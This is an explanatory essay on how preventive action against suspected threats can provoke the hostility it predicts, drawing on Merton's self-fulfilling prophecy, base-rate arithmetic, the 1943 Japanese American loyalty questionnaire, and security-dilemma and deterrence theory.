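# How preventive action against suspected threats can create the hostility it predicts

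## What it means for a threat designation to fulfil itself

A threat designation is the decision to treat a person or group as a possible source of serious harm before they have done any. The designator (whoever makes the decision) may be a state, a police force, a company or an AI system. Preventive action usually follows, meaning surveillance, restriction, detention or attack aimed at people because of what they might do. Such action sometimes stops real attacks, but it can also anger people who had no hostile plans, and their anger can then look like proof that the designator was right to worry. Scholars of war, counterterrorism and policing disagree about how often this happens and whether it is often enough that states and police forces should act differently.

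### The links of the loop

The process has five links.

1. Flag: the designator marks a person or group as a possible threat.
2. Preventive action: the designator watches, restricts, detains or strikes them.
3. Reaction: the targets, or people who sympathise with them, resent the treatment and resist it.
4. Revised estimate: the designator takes the resistance as evidence and raises the estimated danger, which is the chance that someone means harm multiplied by the harm they could do.
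5. Wider action: the higher estimate justifies harsher measures, or the same measures against more people, some of whom react in turn.

A police force might put a youth club on a watch list and stop its members every weekend. Some of them start to swear at officers or run away. The officers write "evasive" and "aggressive" in their reports, and the force cites those reports when it asks for a bigger operation.

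The sociologist Merton (1948) named the general pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. It begins with "a false definition of the situation" that prompts "a new behavior which makes the originally false conception come true". In his parable, a solvent bank fails because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. He also mentioned two nations that believe war is inevitable and answer each other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones until war breaks out. The result is a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the start.

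Merton's definition is too loose to classify real cases. Biggs tightens it in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011) by asking what would have happened had the belief been different. If police charge an unruly crowd and it fights back, there may be no clear answer to whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand, but one can still ask whether it would have gone home had the police held off. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief merely reflected facts that it helped to create.

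A threat designation fulfils itself when four conditions hold. First, the designator's belief must drive the preventive action. If officials wanted a group gone anyway and used the danger as a pretext, they would have acted the same way without the belief. (In one of Merton's examples, white Americans denied Black Americans decent schooling because they believed them inferior, but Biggs suggests this belief may have been a rationalisation of hatred and fear.) Second, the action must cause the hostility. Third, the hostility must be real, since a designator who misreads a calm person as dangerous is only showing confirmation bias. Fourth, someone must mistake the order of events and treat hostility that followed the action as the reason for it.

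Showing that a prophecy can fulfil itself is easier than showing that prophecies often do. Biggs reviewed the research on Merton's own example, the bank run, and found little evidence that runs often caused solvent banks to fail. Studies of American banks in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, found that the banks that failed had already differed from those that survived. Teachers' expectations can raise or lower a pupil's results, but those expectations are usually accurate to begin with. Anyone who claims that preventive action created an enemy therefore has to rule out the possibility that the enemy was already hostile.

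Biggs gives a reason why people who designate threats act on weak evidence. When police decide whether to charge a crowd, letting a violent mob get out of control may have far worse consequences for them than attacking people who would have dispersed peacefully. A small suspicion is then enough for them to act, possibly before they have any better evidence.

### Three histories behind one number

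Suppose a police force lists 40 people in a district as hostile, begins a programme of stops and home visits, and a year later lists 100. At least three different sequences of events could have produced this increase.

The 60 extra people may have meant harm all along. If so, the programme revealed their prior hostility to the police, meaning the intent to do harm that people had before any preventive action reached them. The suspicion was then correct, and without the programme some of the 60 might have hurt someone.

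A rise in recorded threats may also be a detection artefact, meaning that the police are looking harder but behaviour in the district has not changed. More officers write more reports, so a shouted insult that would have gone unrecorded last year is now recorded.

Alternatively, the stops and visits themselves may have turned people against the police. This is provoked hostility, which would not have existed without the preventive action, and the designation has fulfilled itself only in this case.

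Prior hostility is a reason to continue the programme, a detection artefact is a reason to correct the figures, and provoked hostility is a reason for the police to stop or change what they are doing. A real count will often mix all three, and they are hard to separate in data. Merton proposed one simple test, which is to remove the treatment and see whether the behaviour goes away. White trade unionists in the United States justified keeping Black workers out of their unions by saying that Black workers broke strikes. Merton replied that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, and pointed out that the strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had since let Black workers in.

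### Why most flagged people are harmless

How much hostility preventive action can provoke depends on how many harmless people it reaches, and for rare threats that number is very large. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 are planning serious violence. A test that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 people would flag 90 planners and 9,999 harmless people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 people flagged would be a planner. The test is good by ordinary standards, but it produces mostly false positives because the base rate, the share of real planners in the population, is so low.

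Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, states the general limit. Let π be the base rate, and let the likelihood ratio, LR, be the chance that the test flags a real case divided by the chance that it flags a harmless one. For a flag to be right with probability α or better, the test must satisfy

LR ≥ (α / (1 − α)) × ((1 − π) / π).

The imaginary test has a likelihood ratio of 90, but it would need 9,999 for half of its positive results to be correct. Pollanen studies a far less extreme case, the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent felony if released before trial. About 2 to 5% of released defendants are re-arrested for a violent felony. For half of a tool's positive results to be correct, it needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 at a base rate of 3%, and 99 at a base rate of 1%. Current tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6, according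 to published evidence. The same limit applies to human judgement, and rescaling the scores does not help because it leaves the ranking of people unchanged. The true rate may be higher than the figures for released defendants, since judges may keep the most dangerous defendants in jail, but Pollanen answers that even at double the rate, 6%, a tool would still need a ratio of about 16.

Policing one group more closely makes flags on its members less likely to be correct. In a worked example, Pollanen assumes that two groups have the same 3% rate of violence, but that harmless members of one collect more marks on their records because police watch that group more closely. A flag is then correct 64% of the time in the lightly policed group and 11% of the time in the other. The model is stylised and covers a single point in time, so it does not include what happens when the flags guide later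 policing.

If one in a hundred of the 9,999 harmless people flagged turned hostile because of the treatment, the programme would make about 100 enemies while catching 90. The designator would then find 190 hostile people among those flagged instead of 90, so the test would seem twice as accurate as it was. The one-in-a-hundred figure is only an illustration. Many wrongly flagged people will never turn hostile, and the true figure may be close to zero where people barely notice the measure or do not mind it. Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, studied the European Union's automated screening of air passengers, which would produce about 500,000 false positives a year even at an assumed accuracy of 99.9%. The 1,550 Finnish adults they surveyed accepted very high rates of false alarms,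 14.7% on average for air travel. The researchers suggest that Finns' high trust in the authorities may explain this, and they doubt how well people weigh harms that fall on somebody else.

### The loyalty questionnaire of 1943

The American government's treatment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War shows every step of this process. General John DeWitt, the army commander on the West Coast, recommended removing them on the theory that ethnicity determined loyalty, according to a federal commission's later report, *Personal Justice Denied*. By October 1942 the government was holding more than 100,000 people in camps without having charged any of them.

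The next step was well meant. Early in 1943 the War Department wanted volunteers for a combat unit of Nisei, the American-born citizens, and the War Relocation Authority (WRA), the civilian agency that ran the camps, wanted to release loyal people faster. Both used a questionnaire. Question 27 asked men of draft age whether they would serve in combat wherever ordered. Question 28 asked respondents to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States and renounce any allegiance to the Japanese emperor.

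According to *Personal Justice Denied*, the officials had not thought through what they were asking. The law barred the Issei, the immigrant generation, from American citizenship, so answering "yes" to Question 28 would have left them stateless. The WRA soon reworded the question for them. Some Nisei suspected a trick, since forswearing allegiance to the emperor implied that they had once held it. The form for Issei and women was titled "Application for Leave Clearance", and families who had lost homes and businesses feared that a "yes" would send them out to hostile towns with no money. Most people still answered that they were loyal.

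According to WRA statistics cited by Densho (2018), an organisation that documents the incarceration, 4,414 male Nisei at first answered "no" to Question 28, another 715 qualified their answers, and 805 men volunteered for the army. At the Tule Lake camp in California, 42% answered "no" to both questions or did not answer them, compared with under 3% at Minidoka and Amache. The director at Minidoka had consulted Issei leaders before holding any meetings about the form. Different camps held people from different home districts, so management cannot account for the whole gap, but the gap seems too wide for prior loyalty alone to explain. The broadest count, in Densho Encyclopedia's *Questions 27 and 28*, is about 20,000 people who refused to answer, qualified an answer or said "no" at least once.

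The WRA now had a list of the "disloyal" and turned Tule Lake into a segregation centre for them. Morris Opler, an analyst the WRA employed at the Manzanar camp, studied the people bound for Tule Lake, and the National Park Service's *Historic Resource Study/Special History Study* reproduces his findings. Of the 2,242 people on Manzanar's list, only 796 had stuck to a "no" answer, and 630 were children aged 16 or younger. Among the citizens who had stuck to "no", 155 had never left the United States. Opler traced their answers to protest at lost rights and property, fear of eviction from the camp, marriage, and pressure from parents. He thought the people on the list might be those "weakest in health, wealth and future prospects" rather than the least loyal.

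Disturbances at Tule Lake in November 1943 fed demands in the press and in Congress for a way to strip the inmates of citizenship, and in July 1944 a new law allowed Americans to renounce it in wartime. By 21 November the army had counted only 17 properly filed requests. In December the government announced that it would end the mass exclusion and close the camps. Army officers asked men at Tule Lake whether they wanted to leave or to renounce, and many inmates concluded that renouncing would let their families stay. More than 2,000 applications reached the Justice Department on 26 December alone. In total 5,589 people renounced, 5,461 of them at Tule Lake, where they made up 70% of the adult citizens, according to *Tule Lake History*, an online account of the camp. The government could now hold them as enemy aliens. Raymond Best, the camp's director, warned in January 1945 that people were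 trying to convince the authorities they were dangerous in order to keep their shelter.

Historians dispute why people renounced their citizenship. *The Spoilage*, a 1946 study that long remained the main source on the camp, cited harassment by pro-Japan groups among the inmates. In *Tadayasu Abo v. Clark* (1948) the renunciants blamed both the government and "factions of disloyal co-internees". In a related appeal Chief Judge Denman quoted a lower court's finding that fear, intimidation and coercion had deprived the plaintiffs of a free choice. The researcher Teruko Kumei, who with a colleague interviewed more than a hundred renunciants, doubts that the groups forced people to join. She thinks they grew out of bitterness that began with the removal from the coast. Both sides had reason to slant their accounts, because pleading coercion could help people regain their citizenship, while former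 leaders of the groups had a strong motive to deny it. Densho's *Renunciation of citizenship* attributes the vast majority of renunciations to circumstances that had little to do with disloyalty.

This record contains all three histories. The number of "no" answers is partly an artefact, because nobody had asked the question before February 1943. Requests to be sent to Japan are better evidence, since people could already file them before the questionnaire. Densho reports 52 in January 1943, 987 in February and 1,514 in April. The National Park Service's *The Loyalty Crisis at Manzanar* says the programme "brought to the surface grievances" built up over months. Those grievances predated the questionnaire, but much of the resentment came from the removal and the camps, which were themselves preventive action. Some people surely did favour Japan from the start. Nearly all the renunciants later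 asked for their citizenship back, and *Tule Lake History* records that most regained it, though Japan's defeat gave them a reason to ask whatever they had felt in 1944.

The prophecy came true in a narrower sense than DeWitt had in mind. The army had feared that Japanese Americans would help Japan attack, which is very different from refusing an oath or giving up citizenship. However, officials who read the lists now saw people who had done either recorded as "disloyal".

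There are three competing explanations for cases like this. The spiral view is that threats and punishment mostly make the other side more hostile. It draws on the security dilemma, in which one side's steps to protect itself make another side less safe. The deterrence view is that hostile actors are hostile already and that firmness restrains them. The conditional view is that the same action can deter or provoke, depending on how the designator uses it and against whom. These views differ on how much hostility existed before anyone acted, whether pressure reduces or increases it, whether it matters that the pressure falls on whole groups, and whether a designator could tell the difference at the time.

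## The spiral view: prevention makes enemies

On the spiral view, a government that keeps finding new enemies should examine its own precautions before it judges the enemies' character. Historians and political scientists developed the argument to explain wars between states, and criminologists made a similar argument about offenders. The spiral view is most persuasive when neither side initially wanted a conflict.

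### Two frightened sides

Butterfield (1950), in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, observed that people see only the enemy's sins during a war. Much later, historians often find that both sides were partly right and that a "terrible predicament" had set them against each other. In a book published the next year, he traced this predicament to what he called "counter-fear". As Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain the idea in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, leaders feel their own fear and know they mean no harm, but they cannot feel the fear they cause in others, so they fail to see how their peaceful precautions could look like a threat.

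Herz (1950) named the problem the "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Where groups live side by side with no authority above them, each fears attack and gathers power to protect itself. This makes the others less secure, so they gather power too. Herz thought the dilemma applied to individuals as well as groups.

Butterfield and Herz disagreed about whether anyone could escape the loop. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion. Herz believed that adversaries could learn to recognise the other side's hostile behaviour as a defensive response to their own. If Butterfield was right, even a designator who understood the loop perfectly would be unable to escape it.

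The political scientist Robert Jervis did most to turn these ideas into a theory. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) contrasted states with private citizens. Householders can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbors, but states can rarely protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also raid another country's coast and cut it off from its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right that the fleet was directed against Britain, but overlooked how long German trade and colonies had been vulnerable to the British fleet.

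Protecting one place can also create a need to protect others. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years the army found a new region it had to guard to protect "the gateways of India", and that these gateways kept moving further from India.

In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) argues that when the dilemma is at work, dealings between states create strife and do not only reveal an existing conflict of aims. He quotes the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who told a closed party meeting in 1957 that "with our short-sighted policies we drove Turkey and Iran into the embraces" of the United States and Britain. Jervis thinks Khrushchev was almost certainly right that the policy had made the Soviet Union less secure. However, Khrushchev did not discuss whether Moscow would have settled for less influence over its neighbours, so his remark cannot show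 that Soviet aims were purely defensive.

### How a protest becomes proof

The security dilemma explains why the other side reacts, and the spiral model, which Jervis set out in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), explains why the first side misreads that reaction. *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout based on the book, describes the process. One state punishes or threatens another, believing this will make the other behave better. The second state grows angry or frightened, widens its aims and becomes more willing to use force. The first state concludes that the punishment was too mild and applies more. Two states with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way.

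Jervis traces the error to a chain of reasoning. A state's leaders know that their own weapons are for defence, and they assume that other states know this too. They conclude that the others have nothing to fear from them and no honest reason to object, so any state that objects or arms itself must be planning aggression.

At United States Senate hearings in 1949 on the treaty that founded NATO, the Western military alliance, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told Senator Tom Connally that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He added that any nation that claimed to be the target should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. On this reasoning, any Soviet protest would have been a sign of guilt, whatever the Soviet Union intended. An official who reasons this way can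 learn nothing from a suspect's complaint, because innocent and guilty suspects would both complain.

Leaders who do not understand the security dilemma think that money is all they lose by building up their arms, so when in doubt they "play it safe" and build more. Jervis concludes that two such states, even if both are content with the status quo, will very likely end up in more conflict than their situation requires. He thinks the error can be corrected. By the 1970s most American decision makers accepted that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack, and 36% of military officers in one survey considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether the Soviets wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

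The MIT OpenCourseWare handout lists three explanations for why capable officials make this mistake repeatedly. The psychological explanation is that people excuse their own aggressive acts as forced on them by circumstances, and assume the other side sees those circumstances too. The second is that schoolbooks and patriotic speeches leave out the injuries a nation has done to others, so its citizens mistake other nations' old grievances for malice. The third is that leaders may hold a false theory of how states respond to threats. They expect weaker states to "bandwagon", or give in and join the stronger side, but states tend to "balance" by arming and finding allies.

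Planners sometimes leave out the peaceful option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he recommended building. He never mentioned that neither side might build, which would have saved both the money.

### Spirals that need no mistake

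Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* shows that the bad thinking described so far, which better thinking might correct, explains only some spirals. He complains that Jervis never specified what a spiral consists of, and he distinguishes three causes.

| Cause of the spiral | What the actor believes | Does the actor expect a hostile reaction? | Van Evera's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy | "We can only be safe by threatening them" (true) | Yes | None given |
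| Misjudged punishment | "If we threaten them, they will comply" (false) | No | Kaiser Wilhelm II's threats against other powers |
| Misread interests | "We are not harming anything they care about" (false) | No | The American advance towards the Yalu river in 1950 |

In the Yalu case, American leaders did not realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping US forces away from its border with Korea. A state that makes this error harms the other side without meaning to, then treats the response as unprovoked and becomes more hostile itself.

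In the tragic spiral, by contrast, both sides understand the situation. The state knows that its measures threaten others and will likely provoke them. It goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe, and the others respond as it expected. Van Evera prefers to reserve "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception and to call the tragic kind "security dilemma" conflicts, but he accepts that both kinds reinforce themselves in the same way.

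A designator can therefore start a spiral knowingly. A police chief might know that raids on a district will make some residents hate the police, but order them anyway because one bomb-maker probably lives there. This spiral lacks the last feature of a self-fulfilling threat designation, which is mistaking provoked hostility for prior hostility. The raids still create enemies, though, and officers who later inherit the files may make that mistake.

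Better information would not always help, even between sides that both want peace. Booth and Wheeler give two reasons. The first is that most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence. This is why Russian and Chinese planners have worried that American missile defences could protect the United States from retaliation after it struck first. The second is that no government can fully know another's intentions, and a wrong guess may lead to defeat and occupation. Jervis adds that even a government that is clearly peaceful today cannot promise to remain so. In what he calls a "deep" security dilemma, both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, shifts in power or their own high demands for security prevent that bargain.

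The situation is worst when whoever strikes first gains a large advantage. Schelling (1958) studied this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, using a now-famous example. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the man is about to shoot, or may think that the man thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and either belief is a reason to fire. Schelling asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small initial chance of attack, even if both were rational and understood their predicament.

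A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each of two countries could have any of 100 possible leaders, and neither knows which kind the other has. Ten of the 100 would attack no matter what. The other 90 want peace but would strike first if they thought the risk of being attacked was high enough: 15 at a risk of 10%, another 20 at 25%, another 25 at 45%, and the last 30 at 70%.

The risk of attack looks like 10% at first. At that level the 15 most nervous peaceful leaders would strike, and since everyone can work this out, the real risk is 25%. At 25% another 20 would strike, which raises the risk to 45%, and the same reasoning takes it to 70% and then 100%. Both countries attack, although nine in ten of the possible leaders on each side wanted peace. If all 90 peaceful leaders could tolerate a risk of 10%, the risk would stay at 10%. So the result depends on how nervous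 the peaceful leaders are, as well as on how many aggressors there are.

Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, lists Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 and the early Russian and French military preparations of 1914 among the cases driven by fear that the other side would move first. He also counts the killing at Wounded Knee in 1890 as a similar "accidental war". That case is closer to policing than to war between states, since it happened while American soldiers were disarming a Lakota camp that might have used its weapons.

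### From states to suspects

The theory needs some adjustment before it fits a police force and a suspect. States have no authority above them, while a suspect lives under a government far stronger than he is. Jervis contrasted the security dilemma with the situation of ordinary citizens, who can protect themselves without threatening others. But his examples were barred windows and well-lit streets, whereas a watch list or a night in a cell can harm the person it targets. The dilemma can also arise inside a state when groups stop trusting the authorities to protect them. In *The Cycle of Insecurity*, Mitchell (2019) applies it to the conflict in Northern Ireland and argues that it explains how each community's fears sustained the other's.

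Criminologists studied the same problem by looking at the person punished. In *Social Pathology* (1951), the American sociologist Edwin Lemert distinguished primary from secondary deviance. Primary deviance is the original rule-breaking, which may have many causes and need not change how people see themselves. Deviance becomes secondary when people use it, or a role built on it, to defend themselves against others' reactions to them.

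In Lemert's example, a schoolboy plays a prank and gets a mild punishment. Later he causes a disturbance by accident, and the teacher reprimands him again. Then the teacher blames him for something he did not do and calls him a "bad boy" or a mischief-maker. The boy becomes resentful and finds he cannot change how others see him. He may start to misbehave on purpose, particularly if the role brings him standing among other pupils, and this gives the teacher good evidence that the label was correct.

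In a later article, "Paranoia and the Dynamics of Exclusion" (1962), Lemert studied people whose colleagues or relatives considered them paranoid. He found that those around them often did meet in secret, withhold information from them and watch them. This left them without honest feedback to correct their more extreme suspicions. Some had been difficult beforehand, so Lemert was mostly describing how a reaction worsens an existing problem, rather than how it creates one. The same is true of the schoolboy, who did play the first prank. The distinction matters less than it seems for preventive action, because a designator cares whether a nuisance has become a danger.

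If punishment always worked as it did on the schoolboy, prisons would release nobody who had reformed. Lawrence Sherman, an American criminologist, tried to say when it does in "Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance" (1993). He had helped to run experiments in which arrest for domestic violence seemed to restrain men who had jobs and to make unemployed men more violent. By defiance he meant a net increase in offending that comes from a proud and shameless reaction to a sanction. He expected it when four conditions hold together:

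- The offender sees the sanction as unfair, either because officials treated him or his group with disrespect or because the penalty was arbitrary, excessive or undeserved.
- He has weak ties to the official who punishes him or to the community that the official represents.
- He takes the sanction as a rejection of him as a person, when it could have condemned only the act.
- He refuses to acknowledge the shame that the sanction has caused him.

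Sherman also thought defiance could spread. A whole group may react to the treatment of one member, and people who cannot reach the officials who wronged them may take out their anger on someone else.

Preventive action seems to meet most of these conditions more easily than ordinary punishment does. A flagged person has not yet done the harm, so he is unlikely to see the treatment as deserved. The designator acts on what the person is or might become, so there is no act to condemn separately from the person. Groups that attract suspicion often already have weak ties to the authorities. The condition about shame fits less well, because Sherman was writing about people who had broken the law, and an innocent person has nothing to be ashamed of. Sherman's theory also supports the spiral view only in part, because it predicts that a sanction will deter when an offender with strong ties to the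 community finds it fair, and that mixed conditions may leave behaviour unchanged.

### Hostility made in the laboratory

Nobody can be sure what Germany in 1914 or Lemert's schoolboy would have done if others had treated them differently. Psychologists can avoid this problem by choosing at random who is suspected.

Mark Snyder and William Swann ran an experiment with three students in each session, reported in "Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction" (1978). One student, the perceiver, was about to compete against another, the target, in a contest of reaction times. Beforehand, the perceiver read a description of the target as either hostile or not hostile. The experimenters had assigned the description at random, so it was unrelated to the target's actual character, and the target did not know about it. The two players took turns with a "noise weapon", which they could use to distract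 each other with sounds of varying harshness.

Perceivers who expected a hostile opponent used the weapon more aggressively. Their targets did the same when their turn came, and were more hostile than targets whose opponents expected a friendly person. The labels were assigned at random, so prior hostility cannot explain the difference between the groups. The perceivers attributed the targets' behaviour to their character and missed their own part in it.

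In the second half of the experiment, each target played against the third student, who had read no description of anyone. The experimenters had told some targets that their use of the weapon reflected their own personality, and had told others that it reflected their opponent's behavior. Only the targets in the personality group carried their extra hostility into the new game. This is close to what Lemert had described. A person who comes to think of his retaliation as part of his character is also hostile to people who never provoked him.

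Participants can also produce the effect without a planted description. Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski (1970) had students play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Students who planned to compete led cooperative partners to compete too. Those who had planned to compete then judged that their partners had been competitive all along, and tended to believe that most people are competitive.

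A later experiment tested restriction, which is closer to what police and security agencies do. In "The Hidden Costs of Control" (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld anonymously paired players as an agent and a principal. The agent received 120 points and chose how many to give to the principal, who received two points for each point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave him free or require him to give at least a set minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if he was free and exactly the minimum if he was not, so a principal who expected selfishness ought to impose the minimum.

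| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when free | Average given when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 25 | about 12 |
| 10 points | about 23 | about 17.5 |
| 20 points | about 17 | about 25 |

With the two lower minimums, control cost the principal money, because many agents who would have been generous cut back towards the minimum. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the same minimum instead of the principal, which suggests that they reacted more to the principal's distrust than to the restriction. A minimum of 20 points was high enough to make up for the lost goodwill, so the principal gained from control. Distrustful principals had little chance to find out that they were wrong, since a principal who imposes a minimum never sees what the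 agent would have given freely.

The result has held up only in part. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012), in "Hidden Costs of Control", repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with a total of 476 participants. Agents again gave less voluntarily when principals controlled them, but in most of the repetitions the loss was too small to make control significantly worse than freedom. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (2011), in "Legitimacy of Control", found that control did less harm when it did not single out a particular agent, or when the principal used it to protect points that already belonged to him.

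It is fairly well established that control can provoke a bad reaction, but not that this reaction outweighs the benefits, as the original study found. Falk and Kosfeld also measured something milder than hostility. Their agents could be stingy but could not hurt anyone, and refusing to do favours for a police force is much less hostile than attacking it.

### Do small stakes and blank partners matter?

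Critics can object that the stakes in these games were too low. The students risked an unpleasant noise or a few coins, while people who face prison or bombing have much more reason to obey despite their resentment. A further experiment by Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues gives this objection some support. They paid 228 participants a flat fee, so that the points were worth nothing, and this time the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed its benefits. Defiance was stronger when it didn't reduce participants' earnings. If even small payments weaken defiance, large penalties might weaken it much further.

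The partners in these games also began with no aims of their own, while some real opponents want to recover territory or advance a cause. Jervis concedes that some states have such aims. Many British leaders in the 1930s believed that misunderstanding had helped to cause the First World War, and they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with its place in Europe, but Germany was not content, and the policy "helped destroy Europe".

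Defenders of the spiral view reply that injuries, as well as penalties, are larger outside the laboratory. The families in the camps of 1943 had lost their homes and businesses, while the Minnesota students lost nothing comparable when a noise weapon was used on them. People who label others as threats outside the laboratory can also keep acting on that label for months or years, whereas the students had only a few minutes to provoke each other. These differences mean that laboratory results could understate provoked hostility as easily as overstate it, but they don't show which is the case.

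Their answer on prior aims is better. Experimenters deliberately choose partners without hostile aims, so that any hostility that appears must come from the treatment. When a threat is rare, nearly everyone whom preventive action reaches is usually harmless too. In the earlier example, a good test flagged 9,999 harmless people along with 90 who were planning violence. A student who has done nothing and does not know why his opponent is blasting him with noise is a fair model of the 9,999, though a poor one of the 90. The answer is weaker for states, which have few rivals and sometimes face one that has already stated its aims.

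## The deterrence view: the hostility was already there

Some rivals announce their aims in advance and pursue them whatever anyone else does, and the deterrence view treats these rivals as typical. Its supporters think most people who turn on those who took preventive action against them meant harm before that action, and that holding back for fear of provoking them is more dangerous than provoking them. They rely heavily on the British and French treatment of Hitler, and on four arguments that apply to suspects as well as to states.

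### How concessions invite attack

The MIT OpenCourseWare handout describes the deterrence model as the opposite of the spiral model. In both, a state adopts a policy to improve the other side's behavior, but the other side behaves worse. The policy is punishment in the spiral model and appeasement (making concessions to avoid a fight) in the deterrence model.

An aggressor makes a demand and backs it with a threat. The other state gives way, hoping to satisfy it. The aggressor concludes that the threat worked, so it threatens again and demands more. Eventually the appeaser decides to stand firm, but the aggressor has watched it give way every time and does not believe the new warnings, so it pushes further and starts a war. Concessions can also make an aggressor stronger. If police stop patrolling a street because a gang has threatened them, the gang can store weapons there and may soon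 want the next street.

All this assumes that the other side is an aggressor and knows it. Such a state expects others to have recognized its aims, so it takes any concession as a sign of weakness. Deterrence planners have often assumed this hostility without checking for it. In *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, Schaub (2009) writes that American Cold War planners presumed the Soviet Union's motives and estimated its intentions from its capabilities and worst-case scenarios. In *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, Jervis calls deterrence theory the most important American theory of international relations, but complains that its limits are unclear and that it does not explain how a state could change an adversary's motives.

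### The lesson of the 1930s

In 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a German border region where the peace treaty of 1919 banned German troops. Only three battalions crossed to the left bank of the Rhine, and Britain and France did nothing. At Munich in 1938 they let him take parts of Czechoslovakia, and a year later they were at war with him anyway. Winston Churchill said in 1946 that no war in history had been easier to prevent by timely action than the Second World War.

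Record (2005), in *Appeasement Reconsidered*, shows how often American presidents have used this lesson. Truman cited the 1930s over Korea, and both Presidents Bush cited them over Iraq. Lyndon Johnson said that leaving Vietnam would have meant "giving a fat reward to aggression". In 2002 Richard Perle, who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, admitted that attacking Iraq might provoke Saddam Hussein into using the weapons that worried Washington. He still favoured attacking because he thought waiting was worse, just as an early war with Hitler would have been better than the later one.

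Record agrees that appeasing Hitler was a disaster, but doubts that it teaches the lesson the presidents drew from it. He argues that nobody could have appeased Hitler, who wanted to overthrow the European balance of power, or deterred him, because Hitler knew he could not get what he wanted without war. If Record is right, the 1930s are strong evidence that the hostility was already there, but not that firmness restrains it. Standing firm in 1936 or 1938 might have brought an earlier war on better terms, which is an argument for disarming an enemy rather than threatening him.

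Record also thinks that Hitler was a rare case and that most aggressors have limited aims. North Vietnam, for example, wanted only the former French Indochina. Record finds no state since 1945 that has combined Hitler's ambition, military power and willingness to gamble.

British leaders may not have made the mistake the deterrence model describes. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (Ripsman and Levy, 2008) argues that these leaders understood the Nazi threat and made concessions to delay a war they expected until Britain had rearmed. Barros, Imlay and colleagues debated this account with Ripsman and Levy in *Correspondence* (2009). *When states appease* (2014) adds a domestic motive, since Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister at Munich, was under party and electoral pressure to spend money at home. If the main aim was to buy time, Munich provides little evidence of what happens when a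 government sincerely expects concessions to satisfy an aggressor.

### Officers flag people for a reason

Suppose a study finds that people on a police watch list are more hostile than their neighbours a year after being listed. A supporter of the spiral view might blame the surveillance. The deterrence view explains the difference more simply, as a selection effect. Officers put these people on the list because they already seemed dangerous.

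The imaginary screening test described earlier shows how large this effect can be. About one in 112 of the people it flagged was planning violence, compared with about one in 99,000 of everyone else. Flagged people would be almost 900 times as likely to be planning violence even if the police had never approached any of them, so comparing the two groups cannot show whether the police provoked anyone.

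Supporters of the spiral view can reply that selection explains why two groups differ, but not why people change. In the camps in 1943, requests to be sent to Japan rose steeply after the loyalty questionnaire. The same population made the requests before and after, so selection cannot explain the increase.

But selection can also explain why people get worse after being flagged, because officers tend to flag people whose behaviour is already getting worse. A man who joins a militant group in March, comes to police attention in April and buys a weapon in June might have bought it anyway. Researchers can sometimes deal with this statistically, for example by comparing people who barely met the threshold for a flag with people who barely missed it. The noise-weapon experiment avoided the problem by assigning its labels at random.

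The selection argument also depends on how well the evidence used to flag people identifies those who are hostile. General DeWitt chose people by ancestry, which was almost useless for predicting who would help Japan. Even with the imaginary test, which is far better, more than 99% of the people flagged are harmless. Since these harmless people were not hostile when they were flagged, prior hostility cannot explain any violence they later turn to.

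### Angrier but less dangerous

A designator can accept that preventive action makes people angry and still think it worthwhile, because estimated danger depends on how much harm someone could do as well as on whether he wants to do it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a man means to attack, and he could kill 50 people, so the estimated danger is 5 deaths. The police take his weapons and lock him up, and he becomes so angry that the chance he means harm rises to 60%. But he could kill at most one person from his cell, so the estimated danger falls to 0.6 deaths. Criminologists use the term "incapacitation" for preventing harm by taking away someone's ability to do it.

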